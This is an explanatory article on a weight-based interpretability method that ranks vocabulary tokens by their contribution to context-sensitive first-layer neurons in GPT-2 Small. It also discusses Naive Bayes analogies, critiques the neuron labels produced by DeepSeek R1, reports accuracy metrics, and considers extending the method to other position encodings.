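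As a broader check, Gibson calculated D for 1,000 random texts from OpenWebText at position 512, halfway through the longest text GPT-2 can read. For each of the six heads, the values clustered around a common centre, but they varied most for heads 0, 6 and 8. Gibson attributes this to those heads' emphasis on stop words (very common words such as "of" and "and"), whose proportion differs from text to text. Code has an unusual proportion of stop words and produced outliers in heads 6 and 8.

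The earlier post explains the variation in heads 6 and 8 differently, saying that they emphasise keywords. Either preference would make D depend on the balance between common and distinctive words. For prose with roughly average keyword density, the post estimates that treating D as a constant causes an error of at most 25% in the worst heads, such as 6 and 8, and much less in the others.

An error of this size is less harmful than it may appear, because D divides everything that a head contributes. If the true value of D is 25% higher than the assumed one, the approximation overstates the head's whole output by 25%, but this does not change whether a token pushes the neuron up or down through that head. The balance between the six heads can still shift, because the percentage error differs between their denominators.

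### Merging the six heads

D depends on the text, so the weights alone do not determine it. Gibson obtains it from a calibration text, an ordinary passage with an average density of stop words. As before, the current token is "the" at position 512. "The" is convenient because it appears in nearly every kind of English prose and reveals little about the topic.

The calibration text supplies only six numbers, one denominator for each head, so it doesn't need to contain the contexts the neurons respond to. Gibson suggests calibrating on code instead when studying programming text, whose denominators differ from those of prose.

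The remaining task is to follow a token from the heads to the neuron. Let V_h(t) be the vector that head h would add to the residual stream if it gave all its attention to token t. The neuron's input weights, w, turn this vector into a number through the dot product V_h(t) · w. The LayerNorm before the MLP also divides by a scale, s. The head's contribution to the neuron's pre-activation is the average of these numbers over the text, weighted by attention:

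input from head h = Σ (weight of position i) · (V_h(x_i) · w) / s

where Σ means adding up over all positions i from 1 to n.

The vector a token supplies in this formula depends slightly on its position, because its value, like its key, comes from a normalised sum of e(x_i) and p_i. Gibson again replaces p_i with p_n, as if the token were at the current position. The scale s depends on everything in the residual stream at position n, but Gibson reports that it varies little once the current token and position are fixed, and treats it as a constant.

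A simpler model offers some support for treating token and position as separate parts of a value vector. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) analyses a transformer trained on walks across a grid, in which a first-layer head attends almost equally to all earlier positions. The vector the head writes for each token is very nearly the sum of a token part and a position part, even though it comes after LayerNorm, and the interaction between the two parts accounts for less than 0.002% of the variance. The split may not be as clean in GPT-2, because English has a far more varied vocabulary than walks on a grid.

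The six heads average over similar windows of text, so Gibson replaces their slightly different kernels with a single median kernel. Without a shared kernel, the mixture of heads that determines a token's influence would change with distance, and no single number could describe that influence. The need for a shared kernel is also a reason not to include a local head in the circuit.

With these replacements, the contributions of the six heads combine into

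input from the surrounding text ≈ pos_1 · a(x_1) + … + pos_n · a(x_n)

a(t) = Σ c_h(t) · (V_h(t) · w) / (s · D_h)

where this Σ adds up over heads 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10, and c_h(t) and D_h are the content factor of token t and the calibrated denominator in head h. Gibson calls this approximation the contextual circuit. The number a(t) is the contribution of token t to the neuron, before weighting by position. It is large if the heads attend strongly to the token and the vector they move points in the direction to which the neuron is sensitive.

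Once the six denominators are fixed, the formula gives a(t) for all 50,257 tokens and all 3,072 neurons, about 154 million numbers, without running any more text through the model. Ranking the tokens by their contributions to a neuron then suggests what that neuron responds to.

A single token rarely determines the outcome. With 50 equally weighted tokens, a word whose contribution is 5 adds only 5/50 = 0.1 to the pre-activation. Ten such words add 1, and the other forty add another 0.4 even if they contribute only 0.5 each on average.

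The averaging also limits the error from the approximate keys. Moving 5% of a head's attention can change that head's contribution by at most 5% of the gap between the highest and lowest values of (V_h(x_i) · w) / s among the tokens in the text. If these values run from −4 to 6, the error is at most 0.5. It reaches 0.5 only if all the misplaced attention moves from the token with the lowest value to the token with the highest, or the reverse. Gibson argues that the approximation should be reliable for neurons that collect small amounts from many tokens, although the bound would not guarantee a small error for a neuron that depended on one rare word. The measured errors on individual neurons depend on all the approximations together.

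### Close to a bag of tokens

The neuron's weights, w, appear in the formula only through a dot product. Leaving them out gives the combined output of the six heads before any neuron acts on it:

output of the six heads ≈ pos_1 · u(x_1) + … + pos_n · u(x_n)

u(t) = Σ c_h(t) · V_h(t) / D_h

Each token in the vocabulary has one vector, u(t), and the heads produce a weighted average of the preceding tokens' vectors. Every first-layer neuron receives this same average, and the neurons differ only in their input weights.

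The result is close to a bag of tokens, a record of how often each token occurs that ignores order. If every token had its own dimension and all the weights were equal, the average would be exactly a list of token frequencies. GPT-2 Small has only 768 dimensions for its 50,257 tokens, so two different sets of frequencies can produce the same average. Unlike a bag of tokens, the average also preserves a little information about where tokens were, because the kernel decays. With the kernel that falls by a factor of e every 25 tokens, a token 45 positions back has about a fifth of the weight of one 5 positions back.

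This gives the neuron some information about how recent the words are but almost none about their order. Suppose a passage has just ended with "the dog bit the man", and the contributions of "dog" and "man" to some first-layer neuron differ by 4. Swapping the two words would change the meaning of the sentence, but it would change the input the neuron receives from the surrounding text through this circuit by less than 0.02.

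A broad property of a text can therefore reach a first-layer neuron through the contextual circuit only if it changes which tokens the text contains. Dialect, language and subject all do this. Style often does too, since formal and informal writing favour different words. The tokens also reflect some spelling differences, because the vocabulary includes fragments such as "isation". But a sincere passage and a sarcastic one made up of the same words would be almost indistinguishable. The local heads can add some information about order, though only for the last few tokens.

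A walker's position on a grid depends on how many steps it has taken in each direction, not on their order, so ignoring the order loses no information about where it is. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* reports that the average that the first attention layer computes contains the walker's coordinates divided by the number of steps. Recognising a topic is similar, because word counts alone often provide much of the information needed.

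Li, Li and Risteski (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure*, also studied theoretically why training would produce this kind of averaging. They analysed a one-layer transformer that fills in masked words in artificial documents. Each document mixes words from several topics, and no word belongs to more than one topic. They fixed the attention so every position received equal weight and trained only the value matrix, which determines what each token contributes to the average. They proved that in the best solution, under mild regularisation, each visible word supports words from its own topic more strongly than words from other topics.

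In experiments by Li and colleagues, a model restricted to uniform attention did only slightly worse than one that also learned where to attend, so averaging over a document was enough to exploit its topics. When they trained all the attention matrices together from small random values, the value matrix grew during the first 400 steps while the query and key matrices stayed close to zero. Attention was therefore almost uniform at first and became selective only later.

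This supports the idea that a bag of tokens can contain topical information, but it is not evidence that GPT-2 discards word order. The artificial documents had no meaningful word order, and the model had only one layer and no LayerNorm. The proof also assumes infinitely long documents, in which words occur in exactly the expected proportions, so it leaves out the fluctuations that the bounds on D are meant to control.

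In the same study, however, attention in two trained language models, BERT and Electra, depended to some extent on whether a word matched the topic of the current one. Li and colleagues sorted words into 100 topics using Wikipedia and compared attention between different words of the same topic with attention between words of different topics. Attention within a topic was 1.22 to 1.32 times as high in BERT and about twice as high in Electra, while there was no difference in a BERT with random weights.

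If the six heads behave in the same way, a token's content factor will depend on whether the current word is "telescope" or "the". The two results do not conflict, because Li and colleagues removed stop words before making their comparison, whereas Gibson analyses the heads with a stop word as the current token. But Gibson's calculated contributions apply most directly at words like "the", and the average could favour astronomical words more strongly at "telescope".

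The loss of word order applies to the first layer, where the heads average vectors that contain only a token and its position. By the second layer, the vectors also contain the first layer's output, including information about phrases from the local heads. *Positional kernels of attention heads* reports that many second-layer heads in GPT-2 Small also average over a broad window, largely independently of content, while local kernels are common in the third and fourth layers. An average in the second layer could therefore reflect how often a phrase occurs, as well as how often its separate words do.

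Extending the calculation to those layers is harder. The post estimates their kernels by averaging each head's keys over about 500 texts, which assumes that the average content is the same at every position. Deeper layers can also develop positional information that depends on the text, such as which sentence a token is in, which a fixed vector for each position can't represent. Gibson therefore treats the kernels of later layers only as a rough guide.

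## What do the top and bottom token contributions show?

The top contributions to a neuron are the tokens that most raise its pre-activation through the contextual circuit when they appear earlier in the text. The bottom contributions are the tokens that most lower it. Together they often suggest a topic, a dialect or a style of writing. Gibson gives top lists for 155 first-layer neurons of GPT-2 Small, with labels such as astronomy, card games and legal statutes. But each list shows only the extremes of a very long ranking, and a language model selected which neurons to include.

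### From weights to lists

Gibson writes the contribution of token t to neuron j as contribution[j, t]. This is the a(t) of the contextual circuit, calculated with neuron j's input weights. It adds up what the token contributes through each of the six heads, with the softmax denominators held at their calibrated values. The procedure is as follows:

1. Fix the current token as " the" and its position as 512.
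2. Run the calibration text through the model once and record the six denominators.
3. Calculate the contribution of each of the 50,257 tokens to each of the 3,072 neurons.
4. Keep the neurons that have enough large contributions.
5. For each of these neurons, sort the tokens by contribution and read the 50 at each end.

The token " the" includes a space because GPT-2's tokenizer treats the space before a word as part of the token. The same word can therefore be a different token at the start of a line than in mid-sentence, which is why some lists appear to contain duplicates, such as two pound signs for neuron 704.

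The calculation is cheap. None of Gibson's experiments took more than a minute on a single graphics processor.

### Which neurons pass

In step 4, a neuron meets Gibson's criterion if its twentieth largest contribution, ignoring the sign, exceeds 5.0. The cut-off has no theoretical basis. Gibson chose it so that at least 100 neurons would pass.

An earlier version of the rule applied the same cut-off to the single largest signed contribution. A neuron could pass because of one odd token, and a neuron whose only large contributions were negative would always fail. The current rule requires twenty tokens, which makes an accidental pass less likely, and ignores the sign, so large negative contributions count.

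The neuron counts are hard to reconcile. The earlier rule left about 100, yet the appendix alone contains 155, even after further exclusions. The new rule can admit extra neurons only through their negative contributions, because any neuron with twenty positive contributions above 5.0 also has a largest contribution above 5.0. Either many of the appendix's neurons passed because of negative contributions, or another part of the calculation changed, such as the calibration text.

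Neither rule accounts for how often each token occurs. Suppose twenty tokens, which together make up one in every 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, each contribute 6 to one neuron, and all others contribute nothing. The neuron passes, but a stretch of 50 tokens will contain one of the twenty only about 0.5% of the time. Suppose thousands of everyday words contribute between −3 and 3 to a second neuron. This neuron fails, even though a passage whose words contribute 2 on average would raise its pre-activation by 2, which could easily switch it on. The rules therefore select neurons that respond strongly to particular tokens, which are not always the neurons that context affects most.

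### British and American English

Gibson's paper gives both lists only for neuron 704. The top list includes "UK", "London", "BBC", "NHS", "whilst" and "favour". The bottom list includes "Texas", "GOP", "baseball", "gotten" and "favor". Sixteen words, such as "centre/center", "defence/defense" and "programme/program", appear in both lists, with the British spelling in the top list and the American spelling in the bottom list.

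Some entries look strange because of how the tokenizer splits words. The top list contains the fragments "recogn", "emphas", "summar" and "organis", while the bottom list contains the whole words "recognize" and "organized". American spellings were probably common enough in the tokenizer's training text to get their own tokens, but the tokenizer splits "recognise" into "recogn" and an ending, so "recogn" is a sign of British spelling.

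Gibson labels the neuron "Commonwealth vs American English", but "Commonwealth" is a slightly loose fit. Australian names are well represented, but the top 50 contain nothing specifically Canadian or Indian. They also include "Dublin" and the euro sign, although Ireland is not in the Commonwealth.

The bottom list for neuron 704 shows that it contrasts British text specifically with American text. A recipe or a physics lecture with no sign of either dialect would fall somewhere in between. The pairs of spellings show that the way a text is written matters as well as its subject. The top list alone could suggest that the neuron detects British news or politics, but that description better fits neuron 1939, whose top list includes "Brexit", "Corbyn", "referendum" and "midfielder", as well as "Brooklyn" and "Manhattan".

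However, the lists don't completely separate text written in Britain from text about Britain. "London" raises the neuron's activation even in an American newspaper, and "program" lowers it even in a British article on software, where that spelling is normal.

Neuron 300 also responds to British English, but its list is missing. The appendix has a single entry for 300 and 704, and its 50 tokens are exactly those that the main text gives for 704. Two neurons are unlikely to share all 50 tokens, even if their lists are very similar, so the labelling model probably merged the two entries. We therefore can't tell from the lists whether the two neurons respond to different signs of British English, such as spelling for one and place names for the other.

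### Religion, astronomy and code

The list for neuron 508 is one of the easiest to interpret. It includes astronomy words such as "universe", "Saturn", "telescope", "galaxies", "comet" and "Hubble". Some words with other everyday meanings also fit the topic, such as "Curiosity" (a Mars rover), "Horizons" (from the New Horizons probe) and "Milky" (from the Milky Way). The fragments "upiter" and "velength" fit too, as the ends of "Jupiter" and "wavelength".

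Most of these words are rare outside astronomy, so a few of them in a passage are strong evidence of its subject. But many sentences in an astronomy article contain none of them. There, the neuron's input depends on earlier words, whose weight is fading, and on thousands of weaker contributions not on the list.

The tokens for neuron 380, which the appendix labels "Religion and Christianity", require more interpretation. "God", "Christ", "Jesus", "Holy" and "sin" clearly fit the label, but "Paul", "Mary", "Peter", "Joseph" and "John" are also ordinary names. Many other tokens are fragments, such as "Ep", "Phil", "Orig" and "Nic". In a text on Christian theology, these could begin "Epistle", "Philippians", "Origen" and "Nicene", which would suggest that the neuron responds to biblical scholarship rather than religion in general. None of the 50 tokens clearly relates to Islam, Hinduism or Buddhism.

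Gibson describes a second neuron, 1710, as active on religious texts and tests it on the Bible. The appendix has no entry for 1710 and doesn't explain why, so readers can't compare its contributions with those of neuron 380.

Neuron 1498 is active on code. Its top tokens include "import", "struct", "array", "var", "const", "Python" and an empty pair of brackets. The appendix labels it "Programming and System Design", but almost all the tokens would appear in any source file or its documentation, and few concern design.

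Neuron 1498 is one of about two dozen in the appendix with labels to do with programming, software or computer systems. Of the 50 tokens listed for it, 35 also appear in the list for neuron 184, labelled "Programming/Data Structures". The two neurons may still behave differently, because their biases and the sizes of the shared tokens' contributions can differ, but a label based on 50 tokens can't distinguish them reliably.

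The size of each contribution would help, but the appendix doesn't give it. The order of the tokens doesn't show it either, because they seem to run from common to rare. For neuron 704, "pract" probably comes first because it is a common token, not because it has the largest contribution.

### Contributions as evidence

Gibson interprets the contributions as a form of Naive Bayes, a simple method of classifying text by its words. Suppose a text must be either British or American. Naive Bayes starts with how common British texts are and then adjusts for each token, according to how much more often it occurs in British text than in American text:

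log [P(British | text) / P(American | text)] = log [P(British) / P(American)] + Σ log [P(x_i | British) / P(x_i | American)]

where x_i is the token at position i and Σ adds up over the positions in the text. The method is "naive" because it assumes that, once we know the dialect, each token is independent of the others. Each term in the sum is called a log-likelihood ratio. It is positive for a token that is more common in British text, negative for one that is more common in American text, and zero for one that is equally common in both.

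The following frequencies, per million tokens, are invented:

| Token | British text | American text | Ratio | Log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| favour | 50 | 2 | 25 | 3.22 |
| London | 200 | 40 | 5 | 1.61 |
| the | 50,000 | 50,000 | 1 | 0 |
| program | 60 | 180 | 1/3 | −1.10 |
| favor | 2 | 50 | 1/25 | −3.22 |

If 20% of texts are British, the starting odds are 0.2/0.8 = 1/4, and their logarithm is −1.39. Now take a passage that contains "London", "favour" and "program" once each and is otherwise neutral. The total is

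−1.39 + 1.61 + 3.22 − 1.10 = 2.34

which corresponds to odds of about 10.4 to 1, or a 91% probability that the passage is British.

The same numbers show why negative evidence matters. An American travel article might mention "London" four times and use "favor" twice. The mentions of "London" multiply the odds by 5⁴ = 625, and the uses of "favor" divide them by 25² = 625, so the probability stays at 20%. If the classifier ignored "favor", it would put the probability at over 99%.

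In the neuron, the contributions act like the log-likelihood ratios. The bias and the current token set a starting level, like the initial odds. A pre-activation above zero corresponds roughly to classifying the text as British. For a neuron like 508, the two classes would be astronomy and everything else. Few words are strong evidence that a text is *not* about astronomy, because the alternative includes every other subject. This would explain why the bottom lists of topic neurons are often generic.

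### Where the comparison breaks down

Any linear classifier adds a weight for each word to a starting value. In Naive Bayes, each weight is a log-likelihood ratio, which depends only on how often that word occurs in each class. Logistic regression chooses all the weights together to predict the class as well as possible. If "Manchester" and "Liverpool" often occur in the same articles, Naive Bayes counts both in full, while logistic regression can give each a smaller weight to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Both methods would put the two cities near the top of a British list, so the lists alone can't show which method the neuron resembles more.

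One could test whether neuron 704 performs Naive Bayes by counting each token in large collections of British and American text, calculating the log-likelihood ratios and plotting them against the tokens' contributions to the neuron. If it does, the points should lie close to a straight line. Gibson does not report such a comparison. Rare tokens would need some care, because a token that occurs once in the British collection and never in the American one has an infinite ratio unless the counts are smoothed.

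The match is unlikely to be exact in any case. A neuron has only 768 input weights to determine 50,257 contributions, so the contributions can't all vary independently. If the heads produce similar vectors for two tokens, those tokens must have similar contributions, even if their frequencies in British and American text differ.

Naive Bayes also sums the evidence, while the contextual circuit averages it, because the weights of the positional kernel add up to one. If every text had the same length, this wouldn't change the classification, because dividing every term by 50, including the starting odds, doesn't change whether the total is above zero. But unlike an average, Naive Bayes gives more confident predictions for longer texts.

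Suppose the tokens of a British article have an average log-likelihood ratio of 0.05. In Naive Bayes, the evidence adds up to 1.0 after 20 tokens, which is too little to overcome the starting value of −1.39. After 50 tokens the total is 2.5, enough to classify the article as British, and after 500 tokens it is 25, which leaves practically no doubt. The average stays at 0.05 throughout. At the start of a document, the circuit behaves a little more like Naive Bayes than this suggests, because the six heads attend strongly to a marker that precedes the text, which weakens the effect of roughly the first 50 tokens.

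The circuit also gradually loses old evidence. Naive Bayes gives a word the same weight wherever it occurs, whereas a kernel that falls by a factor of e every 25 tokens gives a word 100 tokens back about 2% of the current word's weight. This may be useful when, for example, a British newspaper quotes an American politician at length, because an estimate based on recent words can follow the change, while a running total would still reflect the start of the article. The circuit is therefore closer to a Naive Bayes classifier that uses only the last few sentences, so the evidence in those sentences limits how certain it can become.

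The contributions are averaged with weights that add up to one, so adding 1 to every contribution would have the same effect as adding 1 to the bias. The sign of a contribution therefore means little by itself. A token counts as evidence against British English if its contribution is lower than a typical token's, so the ranking is more informative than the sign.

### How DeepSeek R1 labelled the neurons

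Apart from a few neurons that Gibson discusses individually, the labels come from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in 2025. Gibson gave R1 the top 50 tokens for each neuron and asked it to name the topic and copy out the top and bottom contributions, omitting the bottom ones if they were generic. Gibson also explained in the prompt that the contributions perform Naive Bayes classification, and asked R1 to list under the heading "leniencies" any tokens that seemed out of place.

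R1 also decided which neurons to include. Its instructions were to leave out any that seemed inappropriate or offensive or that had many glitch tokens, and to be "strict in rejecting neurons, but not too strict".

The appendix contains no bottom lists. In 75 of the 154 entries, R1's output includes a note that the list was omitted as generic, and the other entries have no such note. These notes are weak evidence that the lists are generic, because R1 also left out the bottom list for the joint entry on 300 and 704, where it is essential. Without it, R1 labelled the pair "UK Culture and Governance", which misses the contrast between dialects. It's unclear whether R1 was given the bottom contributions, since Gibson mentions giving it only the top ones. R1 also labelled the bottom list generic for neuron 1621, on war, although that neuron's negative contributions appear to reflect a second latent.

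Some of the other labels are doubtful too:

- Neuron 1408 is called "Sports Strategy and Analysis", but with "England", "goals", "manager", "penalty", "loan", "£" and "favour" in its list, it looks more like a neuron for British football reporting.
- Neuron 1292 is called "Health and Nutrition", and R1 describes its topics as coherent. The list contains "protein" and "cholesterol", but also "income", "coins", "apartments", "rivers" and "Mountains".
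- For neuron 1784, on card games, R1 cites "mana" as one of the tokens that support its label, but "mana" isn't in the list.

R1 also treats "Isis" in the British list as an outlier but accepts it for its "historical context". More likely, the token is there because some British newspapers spell the militant group's name that way, while American ones usually write "ISIS".

A few of the lists are incomplete, although the prompt asked for all 50 tokens. The entry for neuron 201, "Environmental NGOs", lists only 24 tokens, nearly all of which fit the label. If R1 dropped the tokens that didn't fit, the neuron would look more coherent than it is.

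### What the published sample leaves out

Gibson reports that most of the neurons above the threshold correspond to particular topics. Readers can't confirm this from the appendix because it omits the number of neurons R1 rejected. If R1 rejected 20, about 89% of the neurons above the threshold would have passed its test, but if it rejected 150, only about half would have. The lists in the appendix are bound to look coherent because R1 was told to remove the ones that didn't.

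Glitch tokens are a common problem when researchers compare neurons with a vocabulary. McCormick (2025) compared the input and output weights of neurons with tokens, found that the closest matches were often all very frequent or very rare tokens, and filtered those results out. Rare tokens may rank highly because a very large contribution from a token that almost never occurs does almost no harm, so training gives the model little reason to correct it. A neuron whose top 50 consists of such tokens could therefore still respond to a clear topic through the more common tokens further down the list. Researchers would miss that topic if they discarded the neuron, but could find it by removing the rare tokens and ranking the rest.

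The prompt's definition of a glitch token is also broad, including tokens that don't look like common words and words that start without a space. It therefore covers "isation" and "recogn", although both are useful evidence of British spelling. The definition could be a particular problem for labeling foreign-language neurons, because GPT-2's tokenizer was built mainly for English and splits most foreign words into fragments. No label in the appendix refers to a foreign language. The closest is neuron 821, "Latin American Culture and Locations", whose list includes the Spanish words "del", "que" and "por". The absence of a French or German neuron from the appendix is therefore not good evidence that the layer lacks one.

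Even a complete set of lists would need to be compared with lists for random directions. Related words tend to have similar embeddings, so the heads may produce similar vectors for "Saturn", "Jupiter" and "telescope". If so, a neuron with random input weights might also have a top list full of related words. To estimate how much of the coherence comes from the neurons, a judge could rate a mix of real and random lists without knowing which is which. Gibson reports no such test of the lists, but does check selected neurons on real text.

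Finally, Gibson withheld several neurons whose contributions were strongly associated with discriminatory material about gender, race and other protected characteristics. A neuron that responds to racist or sexist text is contextual in the same sense as one that responds to astronomy, and it may matter more to anyone studying how GPT-2 treats different groups of people, though most readers would gain little from lists of slurs. Leaving these neurons out of the appendix makes the layer look more harmless than it is. Since Gibson gives neither their number nor their indices, other researchers would have to repeat the calculation to find them.

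## How accurate is the weight-based method, and does it work beyond GPT-2 Small?

In GPT-2 Small, the weight-based method predicts fairly well how much the six contextual heads raise or lower a neuron's pre-activation. On 1,000 random texts from OpenWebText, Gibson found a median correlation of 0.9485 between the predicted and true contributions. That is accurate enough to suggest what a neuron responds to, but often not accurate enough to tell whether it is active at a particular word. Gibson gives no accuracy figures for other models, and most newer models differ from GPT-2 in ways that make the calculation harder.

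### How the test works

For a close look at individual neurons, Gibson chose two texts for each one, a text that should activate it and a control text that should not. The calibration text was not among them. At each position in a text, the test has four steps:

1. Replace the token at that position with " the" and leave the rest of the text unchanged.
2. Run the model on the altered text and record the combined output of the six heads at that position.
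3. Take the dot product of this output with the neuron's input weights. This is the true contribution.
4. Compare it with the contribution that the contextual circuit predicts.

Each position needs its own altered text, so a 500-token passage requires 500 versions. Replacing the current token with " the" makes the comparison fair, because the circuit is also computed as if the current token were " the".

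The predictions worked well for neuron 508 (astronomy) and less well for neuron 1710 (religion). Gibson also shows results for neurons 300 (British English) and 1498 (code). The figures from the 1,000 random texts are more informative, because four hand-picked neurons can't show how well the method usually performs. The code is public, so those figures are also easy to check.

### Correlation and unexplained variance

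The correlation, r, ignores any constant difference between the predicted and true contributions and any difference in scale. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) counts both as errors. In its usual definition,

FVU = Σ (true − predicted)² / Σ (true − mean of true)²

where Σ adds up over the texts. An FVU of 0 means that every prediction is exact, and an FVU of 1 means that the predictions are no better than always guessing the mean. Gibson reports a median FVU of 0.1426 across the context-sensitive neurons.

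Suppose a neuron's true contributions in four texts are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the method predicts 0, 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is 1, but every prediction is too low by 1, and the FVU is 4/5 = 0.8. If the bias and the current token together add −2.5, the true pre-activation is positive in the last two texts, but the predicted one is positive only in the last. The method would rank the texts correctly but wrongly predict that the neuron is inactive in the third.

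Expanding the squares shows how the two measures are related:

FVU = (1 − r²) + (k − r)² + m²

Here k is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the true values, and m is the average error divided by the standard deviation of the true values. With r = 0.9485, the first term is about 0.10. The median FVU is about 0.04 higher, and this difference must come from errors of scale or a constant offset. An offset of about 0.21 standard deviations would explain it alone, as would predictions that vary about 15% too much or 26% too little. These are rough estimates, because the median correlation and the median FVU may belong to different neurons.

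Gibson finds a small systematic bias in some neurons and has no explanation for it. The calibration text could be responsible. If one head's denominator is 10% higher in that text than is typical, the method will underestimate that head's output by about 9% in most texts. Suppose one head typically contributes 3 to a neuron and another contributes −2, for a total of 1. Underestimating the second head's output by 9% changes its contribution to −1.82 and the total to 1.18, and the error will have the same sign in most texts. Repeating the test with several calibration texts would show whether the bias changes with them.

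The square root of an FVU of 0.1426 is 0.38, so the typical error is 38% of the standard deviation of the true contributions, which is larger than readers might expect from a correlation of 0.95. The FVU is a median, so half the neurons have a higher FVU. Gibson describes the correlations as consistently strong but does not give their range.

An earlier test of neuron 1710 tried to predict the whole pre-activation, including the current token, its position and a crude estimate for the remaining heads. The predictions roughly followed the true values and mostly agreed on where the neuron switched on, but they were off by about 0.5 at individual positions. If the true pre-activation is 0.3, the prediction could fall anywhere from −0.2 to 0.8. GELU turns these into about −0.08 and 0.63, so the neuron could look inactive or clearly active. At a true pre-activation of 3, the neuron would look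 clearly active even with the same error.

How much precision researchers need depends partly on how later layers use the neuron's activation. If a later head averages it over many positions, random errors will largely cancel, but a systematic offset will not. If later layers depend on the exact activation at one word, the noise is a serious limitation.

Errors of this size matter less for labelling a neuron, and the weights can be a better guide than the strongest activations. *Positional kernels of attention heads* reports that the OpenWebText examples that most activate neuron 704 are mainly price lists full of pound signs. Some automatic methods therefore labelled it a finance or currency neuron. A pound sign is strong evidence of British text, so these examples fit the neuron's role, but they give a poor idea of how broad it is. The token contributions include pairs of British and American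 spellings, which make the role much clearer.

### Where the predictions fail

Random web pages are a lenient test of a neuron that responds to something rare. Perhaps only a few of the 1,000 texts are about astronomy, so the overall correlation doesn't show how accurate the predictions are within an astronomy article. The vocabulary that activates a contextual neuron can also shift the softmax denominators away from their calibrated values.

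This happens with neuron 1710. The Bible has an unusual density of stop words, and Gibson found that the contextual circuit systematically underestimates the neuron's input on Bible text. The many line breaks between its short verses may also contribute. The denominator is lower than usual for head 6 and higher for head 8.

These two shifts make the prediction too low for head 6 and too high for head 8. The overall underestimate suggests that the heads with lower denominators matter more for this neuron. Because the error only rescales each head's output, the predictions can be biased on the Bible and still rise and fall with the true values.

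Code causes similar problems. Gibson suggests calibrating on code, or grouping texts with similar denominators and calibrating each group separately. Either would make the predictions more accurate, but both require knowing something about the texts in advance, and grouping also requires running many texts through the model.

The start of a document poses a different problem, because the six heads attend strongly to the end-of-text marker that precedes each text. Suppose the marker's content factor is 20, every other token's is 1, and the kernel falls by a factor of e every 25 tokens. The marker would then receive about 41% of the attention at the 20th position but only 1.5% at the 100th. A neuron for British English would therefore get a much weaker signal from the first few sentences of an article than from an equally British passage later.

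Denominators calibrated at position 512 don't account for this effect, so they would overstate the influence of context near the start of a text. The position vectors are also less regular there. *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere* (Gibson, 2025) reports that the vectors' lengths vary only moderately after the first 100 tokens. The method relies on those lengths changing slowly, so it is more reliable later in a text.

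### What the test leaves out

The reported accuracy applies only to the six heads together. The true contribution used in the test excludes the local heads, which respond to phrases, and the heads that detect copies of the current token. It excludes head 11, which spreads its attention over nearly the whole text and might carry some context. It also excludes the bias and the current token's direct effect, so a perfect score would not show that the neuron is ever active.

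The published figures were all measured with " the" as the current token, so they don't show how much accuracy falls at a word like "telescope", where the heads may weight the earlier words differently. Heads 0 and 2 seem to change the most with the current token.

The test also doesn't measure recall, the share of contextual neurons that the method finds, because Gibson scored only context-sensitive neurons. To measure recall, researchers could calculate the six heads' true contribution to all 3,072 neurons on the same 1,000 texts, find the neurons for which that contribution varies most, and count how many of them pass the cut-off.

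The method probably misses neuron 1121, which *Positional kernels of attention heads* describes as matching brackets. Tokens containing an opening bracket contribute about +1 and tokens containing a closing bracket about −1, so the average reflects whether a bracket is still open. If these contributions are on the same scale as the cut-off of 5.0, the neuron falls well short of it.

### Other ways of encoding position

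The method's reach depends first on how a model represents position. In GPT-2, LayerNorm allows only an approximate separation of position from content. Some other designs avoid this problem by keeping position out of the token's vector and adding a number, b, directly to the attention score:

score of position i = q · key_i / √d + b(n − i)

where d is the number of entries in the key and n − i is the distance from the current position. In T5, a Google model, training determines b for different distances. In ALiBi, b is a straight line that falls with distance, at a slope fixed in advance for each head.

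In the first layer of such a model, the key depends only on the token, so the exponential of the score is exactly a position factor times a content factor, and the positional kernel is the softmax of the b values. Gibson points out that these models are easier to analyse than GPT-2 because this step doesn't require approximating LayerNorm. With ALiBi, a slope of 1/25 gives a kernel that falls by a factor of e every 25 tokens, much like the slowly decaying kernels that GPT-2 learned. A model with no position information is simpler still because its first-layer kernels are uniform.

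Even with an exact kernel, the predictions are accurate only if the heads depend weakly enough on content for their denominators to be stable. Gibson has not published a test of this in a T5 or ALiBi model.

Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) are harder. RoPE divides the entries of the query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to its position. One pair contributes

|q| |k| cos(φ + θ(n − i))

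to the dot product, where |q| and |k| are the lengths of the two pairs, φ is the angle between them before rotation, and θ is the rotation per position. Each token has its own φ, so distance and content no longer separate into two factors.

The fastest-rotating pair in the standard scheme has θ = 1 radian. If token A has φ = 0 and token B has φ = π, this pair favours A at distance 0, B at distance 3 and A again at distance 6. The contribution a(t) in the contextual circuit relies on the heads' relative preference for two tokens being the same at every distance, so a single ranking of tokens would be misleading here. A head could even do different jobs at different distances.

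The slowest pairs cause much less trouble. When RoPE rotates 64 entries, the slowest pair turns by only about 0.007 radians over 50 tokens, which hardly changes the cosine. A head that relied mainly on slow pairs could average over a broad window, much as the GPT-2 heads do.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice. *Positional kernels of attention heads* says that the kernel in RoPE models often depends only weakly on the token receiving attention, in which case the original analysis roughly applies. But a preliminary look at Pythia in Gibson's later paper could not rule out heads whose function changes with position, even though Pythia rotates only a quarter of the entries in each query and key.

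Pythia's first-layer neurons can't receive context, so a search for contextual neurons would have to start in the second layer. Neurons there take as input the sum of the token's embedding, the first MLP's output and the first-layer attention heads' output, and only the heads' output depends on the surrounding text. If a researcher could solve the problem of rotary positions, the rest of the calculation would therefore be similar to the one for GPT-2.

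### Deeper layers and larger models

Researchers often use GPT-2 for this kind of work. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* also uses it, citing earlier studies that did the same. Gibson ran some experiments on Pythia and on TinyStories, a family of small models trained on simple children's stories, but studied the contextual circuit thoroughly only in GPT-2 Small.

For models other than GPT-2 Small, the evidence covers the shape of the kernels but not the accuracy of predictions for neurons. *Positional kernels of attention heads* maps the effective token count of every head in several models. Like GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium has many broad heads in the second layer, followed by more local ones. GPT-2 XL shows this pattern to some extent.

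Because many of these second-layer heads depend so little on content, their denominators should be more stable than those in the first layer. If every content factor were equal, the denominator would be constant and the method would not need a calibration text. However, the vectors these heads average already contain information from surrounding words, so the same token can have different vectors in different passages, and there is no fixed list of 50,257 contributions to rank.

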